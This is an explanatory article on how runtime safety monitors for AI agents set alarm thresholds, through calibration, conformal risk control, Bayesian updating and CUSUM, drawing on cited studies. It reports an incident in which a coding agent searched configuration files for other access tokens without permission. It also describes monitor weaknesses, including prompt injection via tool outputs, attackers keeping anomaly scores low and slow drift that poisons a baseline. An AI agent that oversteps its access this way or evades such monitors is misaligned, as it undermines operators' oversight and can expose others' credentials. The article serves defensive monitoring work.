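# Fixed and Context-Dependent Thresholds in Runtime Safety Monitors for AI Agents

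## What a runtime monitor decides and how context can change it

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step, it reads its instructions and the record of the run so far, chooses an action, and receives the result. The action is usually a tool call, such as a shell command, a web request or a file edit. A run can take anywhere from a few steps to several hundred. A runtime monitor is a separate program that observes the agent as it runs and can raise an alarm, request human review, or block an action before it takes effect.

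Many runtime monitors compute an anomaly score, which is higher the more suspicious a step or a run looks, and raise an alarm when the score goes above a threshold. A lower threshold therefore makes a stricter monitor. Designers can fix the threshold before deployment, usually by looking at the scores of a calibration set of past runs. Alternatively, they can let it change with recent evidence, such as failed tool calls, earlier alarms, or prediction error, which is the gap between what a model of normal behaviour expected next and what the agent did.

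### One tool call, start to finish

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents with its own coding agents. In one incident, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens without asking for permission. Those tokens could have belonged to a different job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that blocks this kind of search in Claude Code, the company's coding product.

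The monitor intercepts the search command before it runs. Actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file with a built-in tool or editing inside the project folder, skip the check. A second language model then reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve, or the tools' outputs, where an attacker could plant instructions. This model first gives a quick yes or no. If the answer is to block, a slower pass reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. If that pass also decides to block, the command never runs, and the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. The monitor uses no numerical score, but it still has a threshold. Anthropic set that threshold partly through wording, by ending the quick pass's instructions with a line that tells the model to err toward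 blocking.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general monitoring loop. The monitor keeps a state *s*. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor suspends it and computes the state *s′* that would follow. If the policy forbids *s′*, the monitor blocks the call, discards *s′* and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise the call runs and *s′* becomes the new state. A monitor's context state is the information about recent events that it stores and uses in its next decision. A fixed monitor raises an alarm when the current step's anomaly score *a* exceeds a threshold *h* that is the same at every step. In a context-dependent monitor, the threshold is a function *h*(*c*) of the context state *c*. The monitor raises an alarm when *a* > *h*(*c*) and updates *c* after each step.

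Blocking is one of several ways a monitor can respond to a rule violation. *NEXUS* (2026), a monitor for tool-using agents, bases its response on severity. It always blocks a plan with several critical violations. If there is exactly one, a learned anomaly score determines whether it blocks the plan or asks the user. High-severity violations go to the user for confirmation, and medium-severity ones go back to the agent for revision. Monitors also differ in when they act. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes monitors that only flag a violation, monitors that react afterwards to limit the damage, and monitors that intervene before the bad action happens. Claude Code's monitor is in the last group.

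### How to measure its mistakes

The false alarm rate is the share of safe runs on which the monitor raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of unsafe runs on which it raises one (called power in statistics and often recall in machine learning). Precision is the share of alarms that are raised on unsafe runs.

Anthropic measured its errors per tool call. On a sample of 10,000 real calls from employees' sessions, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of the benign ones, and adding the slower pass cut that to 0.4%. The price was detection. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the quick pass missed 6.6% and the two passes together missed 17%. (With so few cases the margin is wide. The true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%.)

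A low false alarm rate per call can become a high rate per run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes earlier work by Schirmer and colleagues in which a single step over the threshold flags the whole output. Under that rule, a 0.4% false alarm rate per call would put at least one false alarm in about a third of safe runs of 100 checked calls, if the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the difference between the two rates shows why a false alarm rate means little without its unit. Anthropic accepts some false blocks and limits their effect, so the agent usually needs only one retry.

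Detection delay is how long after trouble begins, or how far into a run, the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor can have a high detection rate even if its alarms come late. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a missed detection as an unsafe sequence on which the monitor never raises an alarm, so an alarm on the last step counts as a success even if the damage occurred on the second step.

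*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and co-authors, 2026) presents a monitor designed to warn of violations before they happen. It learns from past runs the probabilities of moving between a small number of symbolic states, such as "stove on, agent out of the kitchen", and uses them to estimate the chance that the current run will reach an unsafe state. In driving scenarios, the maximum warning time was 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that produced no false alarms. Stricter thresholds increased the maximum to 38.66 seconds. Typical warnings came closer to the violation.

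### Why most alarms can be false

None of these rates tells an operator how far to trust an alarm, because precision also depends on how often runs go wrong in the first place. Take 10,000 runs of which 1% are unsafe, and a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It catches 90 of the 100 unsafe runs. It also raises an alarm on 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Of 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%. Now let 20% of the runs be unsafe and leave the monitor alone. It catches 1,800 of 2,000 and raises 400 false alarms, and precision rises to about 82%. With *b* for the share of unsafe runs (the base rate), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

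precision = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

The formula is Bayes' theorem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to the search for attackers in computer logs. The paper considers a hypothetical small site with a few dozen machines that has a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching about ten records. Even if a monitor detects every intrusion record, its false alarm rate must be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces this share, called precision, only from 66% to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces precision to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

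Axelsson expected a security officer in that position to start ignoring alarms, though the evidence then available came from power stations and paper mills, not from computer security. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands however long the session had run. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code and had less to lose, but real users approve 97% of such prompts.

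Serious trouble probably occurs in far fewer than 1% of ordinary runs. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents, and no real run reached the highest severity level. These figures are only a rough guide to the base rate, because the number of alerts is not the number of unsafe runs. If one run in 10,000 were unsafe, about one in 560 alarms from the monitor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms would be correct.

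The same arithmetic supports using context. Suppose an operator wants at least half of all alarms to be correct, at 90% detection. When 1% of runs are unsafe, the false alarm rate can be at most 0.9%. When 20% are unsafe, it can be as high as 22.5%. No single threshold suits both situations, and a monitor that ignores recent events wastes any information they carry about which situation the agent is in. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are few, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a set of waiting-time policies for responding to signals.

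### Two older fields

Runtime verification checks one execution of a program against a stated property, whereas older methods such as model checking try to cover every possible run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, and argues for at least three verdicts, which are true, false and inconclusive. Take the property "no deployment until the tests have passed". It becomes permanently false if a deployment comes before the tests pass, and permanently true if the tests pass first. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive. The same deployment call can therefore be a violation in one context and harmless in another, even though the monitor uses no threshold. Leucker and Schallhart also require impartiality, which means a monitor should not settle on true or false while some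 continuation of the run could still overturn the verdict. A monitor that raises an alarm on a suspicious score gives up impartiality to act sooner, which leads to false alarms. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) extended the theory to monitors that estimate a number, such as a server's average response time, and showed that for some quantities every gain in precision requires more memory.

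Anomaly-based intrusion detection builds a profile of normal activity and flags large departures from it, so it needs no stated property. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) gives the example of a network where web traffic normally takes up 13% of the bandwidth during working hours, and the detector sends an alert when the share climbs well above that. The method can catch new attacks, but it also produces many false alarms because unusual activity is often harmless. For example, a monthly maintenance job that moves large files may never have run while the profile was being built. A static profile goes stale as the network changes, so some systems use a dynamic profile that keeps adjusting. SRI's NIDES system, for instance, learned what was normal for each user, group and remote host. However, an attacker who moves slowly enough can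 get a dynamic profile to include malicious activity as normal.

### A burst of errors, read two ways

Suppose six of the last ten tool calls by the agent with the authentication error have failed, when normally almost none do. Two common responses are to raise the monitor's threshold and to lower it.

A risk score is a context state that adds up warning signs, and the monitor gets stricter as the score grows. CUSUM, a running total of small deviations, is a classic way to add them up. An adaptive baseline is a context state that tracks what has recently been normal, so the threshold moves with it and may loosen.

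Suppose an ordinary call has an anomaly score of 0.2 and a failed call has a score of 0.6. Three monitors start with a threshold of 0.70, and then six of the next ten calls fail. The fixed monitor's threshold stays at 0.70. The monitor with a risk score lowers its threshold by 0.02 for each failure among the last ten calls, to 0.58. The monitor with an adaptive baseline keeps its threshold 0.5 above the average score of the last ten calls. That average rises from 0.20 to 0.44, so the threshold rises to 0.94.

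| Possible next step | Anomaly score | Fixed (0.70) | Risk score (0.58) | Adaptive baseline (0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retries the call, and it fails again | 0.60 | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| The agent searches for other access tokens | 0.65 | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| The agent sends a token to an outside address | 0.90 | alarm | alarm | no alarm |

If the agent is hunting for tokens, only the risk score leads to an alarm at the search. The adaptive baseline lets even the last step through, though it would have flagged the same step had it come ten calls earlier. If the cause is a server outage, the risk score leads to alarms over harmless retries. If a tool update has permanently raised the scores of harmless calls above 0.70, the fixed monitor will raise false alarms until someone resets it, and the risk score may add to them, while the adaptive baseline will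 adjust to the new scores on its own. Choosing a risk score assumes that a burst of anomalies means a higher share of runs are unsafe, while choosing an adaptive baseline assumes that safe runs have started to look different.

Tool errors alone are weak evidence of whether an agent's run has gone wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that reads only the records an agent already produces. The researchers corrupted 374 tool calls but kept them valid in form, so they executed normally. The monitor's first layer fired on 3.2% of those runs, compared with 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the corruption. The signal also depended on the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. Once the harness showed the model which parameters each tool accepts, malformed calls largely disappeared, and the monitor did worse than chance at identifying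 the bad runs.

Agent monitors differ in whether they become stricter or more lenient after they intervene. Claude Code stops approving actions automatically and returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the count of blocks serves as a crude risk score. *RATION* (2026) keeps running totals of an agent's tool use and, when a call would take a total past a behavioural threshold, holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. After each such intervention, it multiplies that threshold by 1.5 to avoid interrupting the agent again at the same level of activity. Two interventions raise a limit of 10 to 22.5, but *RATION* still blocks calls that break an explicit rule.

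## Setting a fixed threshold from past runs

All three monitors in the token-hunting example started from a threshold of 0.70. Someone has to choose that number, and a choice that looks natural can cause far more false alarms than intended. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), a scoring model estimated, after each step of a run, the probability that the agent would reach a correct answer. One rule tested in the paper stopped a run as soon as the estimate fell below 0.4, with the aim of keeping the false alarm rate to at most 40%. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, it stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded. Rescaling the estimates to match observed success rates did not keep false alarms within the limit either. Even if an estimate is right on average at each step, it may fall below the threshold at some point in many runs that would have succeeded.

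A safer way is to choose the threshold from the scores of past runs:

1. Choose an anomaly score that the monitor can compute at every step.
2. Collect past runs and label each one safe or unsafe.
3. For each safe run, write down the highest score it reached at any step.
4. Decide what false alarm rate to tolerate.
5. Take the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate within that limit, with an allowance for the size of the sample.

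A single step over the threshold raises an alarm, so a low false alarm rate per step can become a high rate per run. The rate per run is hard to predict because steps in a real run depend on each other in ways that are difficult to model. Using only the highest score from each run, and treating each run as one observation, avoids having to model that dependence.

It is better to compare scores by their detection rate at the false alarm rate the operator can accept than by AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, which researchers often use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a test in which attackers tried to hijack an agent with instructions hidden in a tool's output. A score computed from the agent's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms. Scores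 can also be too coarse. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the original scores of two older log-anomaly detectors took so few distinct values that no usable threshold met the limit on false alarms, so they had to replace those scores with finer ones.

Labelling errors also affect the threshold. If a few high-scoring unsafe runs are labelled safe, they raise the threshold, and the monitor misses more unsafe runs than it should.

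### Conformal risk control

For the last step, Schirmer and colleagues, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Let *n* be the number of safe calibration runs and *k* the number of them that would trigger an alarm at a given threshold. The designer takes the lowest threshold for which

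(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ tolerated false alarm rate.

With 199 safe runs and a tolerance of 5%, *k* can be at most 9, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is exactly 5%. The designer sorts the runs by their highest score and sets the threshold equal to the tenth score from the top, so nine runs score above it.

The method works because a new safe run from the same source as the other 199 is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It raises an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 200. The "+1" in the formula counts this new run as a false alarm in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general result for any bounded measure of error that never increases as the threshold becomes more lenient. False alarms meet this condition because raising a fixed threshold can never add one. If no two scores are tied, the average false alarm rate differs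 from the tolerance by at most 1/(*n* + 1), which is half a percentage point here.

The correction changes nothing at *n* = 199, since a plain 5% of 199 also allows at most nine alarms, but it matters for small samples. One alarm in 20 safe runs is a rate of 5%, yet the formula gives 2/21, or 9.5%, so the method allows no alarms in those runs. With fewer than 19 safe runs, it can meet a 5% limit only by using a monitor that never raises an alarm. A 1% limit requires at least 99 safe runs, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

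Those minimums become an obstacle when unsafe runs are rare. If one run in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor detects 90% of unsafe runs, its false alarm rate must be about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be correct. Guaranteeing that rate takes more than 11,000 safe calibration runs and a threshold that none of their scores exceeds.

### An average guarantee and a stricter one

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, but the designer has only one. If the threshold allows nine alarms in 199 runs, the actual rate would be above 5% for about 46% of possible calibration sets, and above 7.5% for about one in fifteen.

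Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a high-probability version from Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues' *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021). The designer picks a second number, δ, such as 10%. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate for each candidate threshold and takes the lowest threshold whose bound is within the tolerance. With this threshold, the true false alarm rate stays within the tolerance for all but a share δ of calibration sets. How much this raises the threshold depends on the bound used. The table shows the effect for 199 safe runs, a 5% tolerance and δ = 10%.

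| Rule | Calibration alarms allowed | Average true false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | 9 | 5.0% |
| High probability, exact binomial bound | 5 | 3.0% |
| High probability, Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 4 | 2.5% |
| High probability, simple Hoeffding bound | no threshold qualifies | – |

The simple Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate, which is 7.6 percentage points here, more than the whole tolerance. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound whenever the error is yes-or-no, as a false alarm is. Schirmer and colleagues used Hoeffding–Bentkus, so their stricter monitor had a slightly lower detection rate than necessary. The gap between the average guarantee and the stricter one narrows with more data. With 1,999 safe runs, the average guarantee allows 99 alarms and the exact binomial bound allows about 87. The stricter guarantee also requires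 a larger minimum sample. For a 5% limit, it needs at least 45 safe runs at δ = 10% and 59 at δ = 5%.

A robot study shows how the average and high-probability guarantees differ in practice. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) monitored a model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, looking for task failures. They repeated the calibration on 14 splits of their simulated data, each with 66 to 90 successful runs. With a 20% tolerance and the average guarantee, the false alarm rate on familiar tasks averaged 19.2%, as intended, but it stayed within 20% in only 57% of the splits. A high-probability method produced a threshold in only half of the splits, partly because Podolinsky and colleagues also required it to guarantee a minimum detection rate. In those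 splits, the false alarm rate always stayed within the limit, and the monitor caught 58% of failures before they happened, compared with 73% for the average guarantee across all the splits.

The average version suits an operator who recalibrates often or runs many monitors, so that high and low rates even out, or whose false alarms lead to nothing worse than a retry. The stricter version suits an operator who will run a single threshold unchanged for months and whose review team's workload depends on it. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the stricter version where a single safety violation would be serious and calibration data are plentiful. That advice is backwards when the limit is on false alarms, because a stricter limit makes the monitor more lenient, so it misses more unsafe runs.

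If missed detections are the main worry, the designer can limit them directly by calibrating on unsafe runs and choosing the highest threshold for which (missed runs + 1)/(unsafe runs + 1) is within the tolerance. With 39 unsafe runs and a 10% tolerance, the monitor may miss three of them. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems and found that the limit held, though the false alarm rate was high at low miss rates. Finding unsafe runs is likely to be the harder part, because they are scarce in ordinary use.

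### Four tests against monitors that add up evidence

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of the fixed threshold with two versions of E-valuator. E-valuator learns how the sequence of scores differs between good and bad runs and raises an alarm once enough evidence has built up. Its alarm level comes from theory in one version and from calibration runs in the other. All four monitors received the same scores and calibration data.

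Two of the tests used MATH, a set of mathematical problems that a model solves step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. Another model, o3-mini, labeled the solutions by checking their final answers, and a model trained to judge single steps of mathematical reasoning scored them. The third test used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try over several turns to get harmful answers out of a model. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored each conversation after every turn. The fourth test used FineHarm, a set of single exchanges. A small model trained on the same dataset scored them token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

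False alarms stayed within the limit except with the theory-based version of E-valuator, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. It also had the highest detection rate there, so part of its apparent advantage came from raising more false alarms than allowed.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, gives approximate figures for the average-guarantee monitor and E-valuator at a 20% tolerance. The delay is the share of the run completed before the alarm, averaged over the unsafe runs the monitor caught.

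| Test | Detection rate, fixed threshold | Detection rate, E-valuator | Delay, fixed threshold | Delay, E-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On MATH, the fixed threshold tied on detection and was faster. Results on FineHarm were close, although Schirmer and colleagues report slightly higher detection and earlier alarms for the fixed threshold across tolerances. On the red-teaming conversations, its detection was clearly worse. This may be because Llama Guard, which was not built to spot harm early in an unfolding conversation, produced scores that were too weak individually but informative in combination.

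The fixed threshold's speed on those conversations is less impressive than it looks, because the average excludes every conversation the monitor missed. If E-valuator caught the same 32% just as early and another 22% almost at the end, its average delay would still be about 55%. We can't tell from the figures how much of the gap comes from slower alarms and how much from extra, late catches.

On MATH, as expected, the high-probability threshold caught fewer wrong solutions than the average threshold did, and its alarms came slightly later. Its detection rate was roughly the same as for the version of E-valuator that sets its alarm level from calibration runs. On the red-teaming conversations, that version of E-valuator had the highest detection rate of the four monitors.

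With the same false alarm limit, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) can vary widely between models. Haiku gets 10% of the problems wrong, so at a 20% false alarm rate and 75% detection, about 29% of alarms are correct. Mistral gets 74% wrong, so at the same false alarm rate and 80% detection, about 92% are correct. Conformal risk control does not guarantee a minimum precision because it limits only one of the two error rates.

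Schirmer and colleagues also scored each of Mistral's steps by its least probable token. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already assigns a probability to each token as it writes. A very improbable token may mean that the model was unsure at that step. Near a 30% tolerance, monitors using this score caught about half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% when they used the trained step-judging model. The false alarm limit works with any score, but a weaker score catches fewer wrong solutions.

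### Conflicting evidence

Sadhuka and colleagues had already tested a calibrated fixed threshold as a baseline for E-valuator, and it did worse. They calibrated it with a high-probability bound. On HotpotQA, with a 40% tolerance for false alarms, it caught 36% of the failing runs, while E-valuator caught 78%. The fixed threshold's actual false alarm rate was only 12%, far below the tolerance. One possible cause is tied scores. For the tool-using agents in their tests, a language model wrote its probability estimate as text, and such estimates tend to cluster on a few round numbers. On MATH, with a 30% tolerance, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every other method took at least 6.8.

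The two papers disagree about speed on the same set of problems, but they differ in which models wrote the solutions and which scored them. One paper measured delay in steps, and the other measured it as a share of the run. The safest reading is that a fixed threshold does well when the latest score already sums up the run, and falls behind when the evidence is spread over many steps. In either case, a fixed threshold has a practical advantage because it doesn't need enough calibration runs that reach each step number. E-valuator does, because it trains a separate classifier for each one.

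None of Schirmer and colleagues' tests involved an agent using tools. Huang and colleagues applied the same highest-score calibration to agents that browse the web, serve customers, and work at a command line. With a 10% tolerance, their monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. The threshold was fixed, but the score took earlier steps into account, because it came from a small recurrent network that updates a summary of the run after every step.

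### When new runs differ from the old ones

Both guarantees assume that deployment runs resemble the calibration runs. The average version requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new run in among the old ones does not change the probabilities. The high-probability version requires the slightly stronger condition that the runs are independent draws from one distribution.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this is hard to maintain for agents because each step depends on what came before, and early decisions change which situations the agent meets later. Treating each whole run as one unit handles dependence within a run, but it does not help when the runs change, for instance because the model is updated, a tool is added, or new users bring different tasks.

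A change of tasks alone can push a fixed threshold's false alarm rate above the intended limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* drew the calibration and test cases for its hijacking test from separate sets of user tasks. It calibrated the thresholds on 100 safe cases, using a high-probability bound and a 10% tolerance for false alarms. On the test cases, the three main scores had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20%. If the test cases had matched the calibration cases, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%.

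The average guarantee held up even less well in the robot experiments. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved to tasks missing from the calibration data, the false alarm rate at a 20% tolerance rose to 37% on average. With the high-probability method, the rate averaged 15.5% and stayed within the limit in 71% of the splits where the method gave a threshold. That method's extra caution seems to have limited the effect of the shift, although the theory doesn't guarantee this, and the method gave no threshold for half of the splits.

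Other results are milder. In Huang and colleagues' tests, which drew calibration and test runs from the same benchmarks, false alarm rates ranged from about 7% to 13% against the 10% tolerance. Every version of the monitor exceeded that tolerance on one benchmark, but the versions shared their calibration and test runs, so this looks more like one unlucky draw than repeated failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another study of robot monitors, reports that successful runs scored much the same on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and presents this as a sign that thresholds carry over to new tasks. An operator can make the same check by comparing the highest scores of recent safe runs with those in the calibration set. If the scores have drifted, the operator needs to recalibrate the threshold or use a monitor that updates it during deployment.

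The false alarm guarantee concerns only safe runs, so an attacker does not break it. An attacker who learns to keep the anomaly score low reduces the detection rate, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also has a gap when a monitor blocks an action and lets the agent carry on, as Claude Code's does. It limits the chance that a safe run raises any alarm, but it does not limit the number of further alarms after the first block, when the agent is in a situation that the calibration runs may never have contained.

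### What one constant threshold leaves out

The guarantee also averages over all safe runs, so some kinds of run, such as long ones, can have a much higher false alarm rate than others. Suppose each safe step has an independent 0.25% chance of crossing the threshold. Runs of five steps then raise a false alarm about 1.2% of the time, and runs of fifty steps about 12%. If a little over a third of the runs are long, the overall rate is 5% and the monitor meets its target, but the users with the longest tasks get most of the interruptions. The rate can also vary with the type of task. In the hijacking test, one monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where both of its false alarms occurred.

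Scores may also depend on the step number, a limitation that Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge. A scoring model may be unsure about any solution after one step and grow more confident as it sees more steps. A score of 0.6 would then be normal at the first step but a sign of trouble at the tenth, and no single threshold could treat both correctly.

One remedy is to let the threshold vary with the step number but fix the whole curve before deployment. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the threshold at step *t* is *μ*(*t*) + *q*·*σ*(*t*), where *μ*(*t*) is the mean score of safe runs at that step and *σ*(*t*) measures their usual spread. The designer uses a separate set of safe runs to choose *q*, a single number for all steps, so that only the tolerated share of safe runs ever scores above the curve. The false alarm guarantee still depends on new runs resembling old ones.

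A step-dependent threshold does not always work better than a constant one. In Podolinsky and colleagues' comparison on familiar tasks, at a 20% tolerance, the constant threshold caught 73% of failures before they happened and the step-dependent one caught 54%, with similar false alarm rates (19% and 18%). Their own score comes from a recurrent network that reads the whole run so far, so it may already account for how far along the run is. A step-dependent threshold is more useful when the score does not take this into account.

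## Adding up evidence across an agent's steps

A threshold that varies only with the step number doesn't account for what happened at earlier steps. Suppose two runs have the same anomaly score at step 20, one after nineteen ordinary steps and the other after a string of mildly suspicious ones. The second run is more likely to have gone wrong, so weaker evidence at step 20 should be enough for an alarm, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much weaker.

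### How strong the evidence has to be

Let *p* be the probability, before the latest step, that the run is in trouble. The likelihood ratio *L* of the latest step is its probability in an unsafe run divided by its probability in a safe run. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by *L*:

new odds of trouble = *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

An alarm is a mistake if the run is safe, and silence is a mistake if it is unsafe. On average, the alarm is the cheaper choice when the new odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

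*L* > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Suppose a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so the cost ratio is 0.1. At *p* = 1%, the latest step must be 9.9 times as probable in an unsafe run as in a safe one to trigger an alarm. At *p* = 20%, the required ratio falls to 0.4, so a step that is twice as common in safe runs (*L* = 0.5) still triggers an alarm. When *p* is above about 9%, the required ratio is below 1, so the monitor should raise an alarm unless the latest step is sufficiently more common in safe runs.

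The odds after one step are the starting odds for the next, so *p* changes during the run. Suppose *p* starts at 1% and three steps in a row each have a likelihood ratio of 3. The threshold is 9.9 at the first step, 3.3 at the second and 1.1 at the third, so the monitor raises an alarm at the third step. A monitor that compared each step's ratio with 9.9 would not raise one. An equivalent rule with a fixed threshold raises an alarm when the product of all the likelihood ratios so far exceeds 9.9. Here the product is 3, then 9, then 27, so the alarm again comes at the third step.

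Multiplying the likelihood ratios is only correct if each one is calculated given the earlier steps. If a server goes down, the second call is almost certain to fail once the first has failed, whether or not the agent is misbehaving, so the second failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A monitor that treats every failure as new evidence with a ratio of 3 would raise its estimated probability of misbehavior from 1% to 88% after six failures from one outage.

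The rule also compares raising an alarm now with never raising one, but a monitor can usually wait one more step. If waiting carries little risk, the best threshold is somewhat higher, but waiting is risky when the next action might be irreversible.

There is some direct evidence that the Bayesian approach helps with agents. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) compared several ways of spotting wrong outputs. A probability built up from several tool results beat the next best method by 6.5% on average. A plain count of how often tools succeeded, which gives every result the same weight, did best only on a set of medium-difficulty problems that the agents often solved directly.

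### CUSUM and its moving threshold

Adding logarithms turns the Bayesian product into a sum. CUSUM, which Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, is a sum of this kind. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which a step's anomaly score exceeds the average for healthy steps. After each step the monitor computes

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *z* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

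The constant *k* comes from the likelihood ratio. Suppose healthy values of *z* follow a bell curve around 0, and trouble shifts the curve up by δ. The logarithm of one step's likelihood ratio is then δ(*z* − δ/2). With *k* = δ/2, each step adds its log likelihood ratio, divided by δ, to *S*. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university slides, gives *k* = 0.5 as the common default, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. If the shift is exactly δ, CUSUM has the shortest average delay of any method with the same average time between false alarms. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of how agents reuse memory, credits this result to Lorden, Moustakides and Lai.

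The floor at zero is the only real departure from the Bayesian product. Without it, fifty ordinary steps with *z* = 0 would take the sum to −25. If the agent then read a web page with hidden instructions and every later step scored 1.2, the sum would take 36 steps to return to zero. The floor prevents this delay, which makes sense if trouble can begin at any point in the run.

A fixed limit on the sum is the same thing as a moving limit on the single step. The alarm condition is previous *S* + *z* − *k* > *h*, and moving the terms around gives

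*z* > *h* + *k* − previous *S*.

Suppose *h* = 4, *k* = 0.5, and each of an agent's steps scores *z* = 1.2, which is a little unusual but not alarming on its own.

| Step | *S* before the step | Limit on this step's *z* | *S* after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 (alarm) |

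The alarm comes at step 6. A monitor with a per-step limit of 3 would never raise one, however long the run continued. *S* is therefore a context state that works as a risk score. It also decays, because an ordinary step with *z* = 0 subtracts 0.5. Seven ordinary steps after step 5 would bring it back to zero.

How much time this saves depends on the size of the shift. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, compares a per-step limit of three standard deviations with a CUSUM that has *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. With no shift, the per-step limit raises a false alarm every 370 steps on average and CUSUM every 465. After a shift of one standard deviation, the per-step limit takes an average of 44 steps to raise an alarm and CUSUM takes 10.4. After a shift of three standard deviations, the per-step limit is faster, because half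 of all steps exceed it. It takes two steps on average, while CUSUM takes between two and three.

CUSUM is poor at catching an isolated bad step. In the worked example, it would let a first step with *z* = 4 pass, while a per-step limit of 3 would catch it. This matters because a harmful action, such as sending a token to an outside address, can take only one step. An operator can run both limits, but the two must then share the allowance for false alarms.

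A CUSUM can also miss shifts smaller than *k*. If trouble raises the average *z* only to 0.4, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and only a chance run of high values takes it over the limit. *Many Steps into One* points out that analyses of a badly tuned CUSUM mostly exclude this case by assuming that trouble still pushes the sum upward.

### Setting the limit for agent runs

The figures for factory charts are calculated for independent readings, but an agent's steps are not independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors instead look for a change in how each score depends on earlier scores. Designers can avoid modelling this dependence by choosing *h* from the highest *S* in each safe calibration run, as they would for a fixed threshold.

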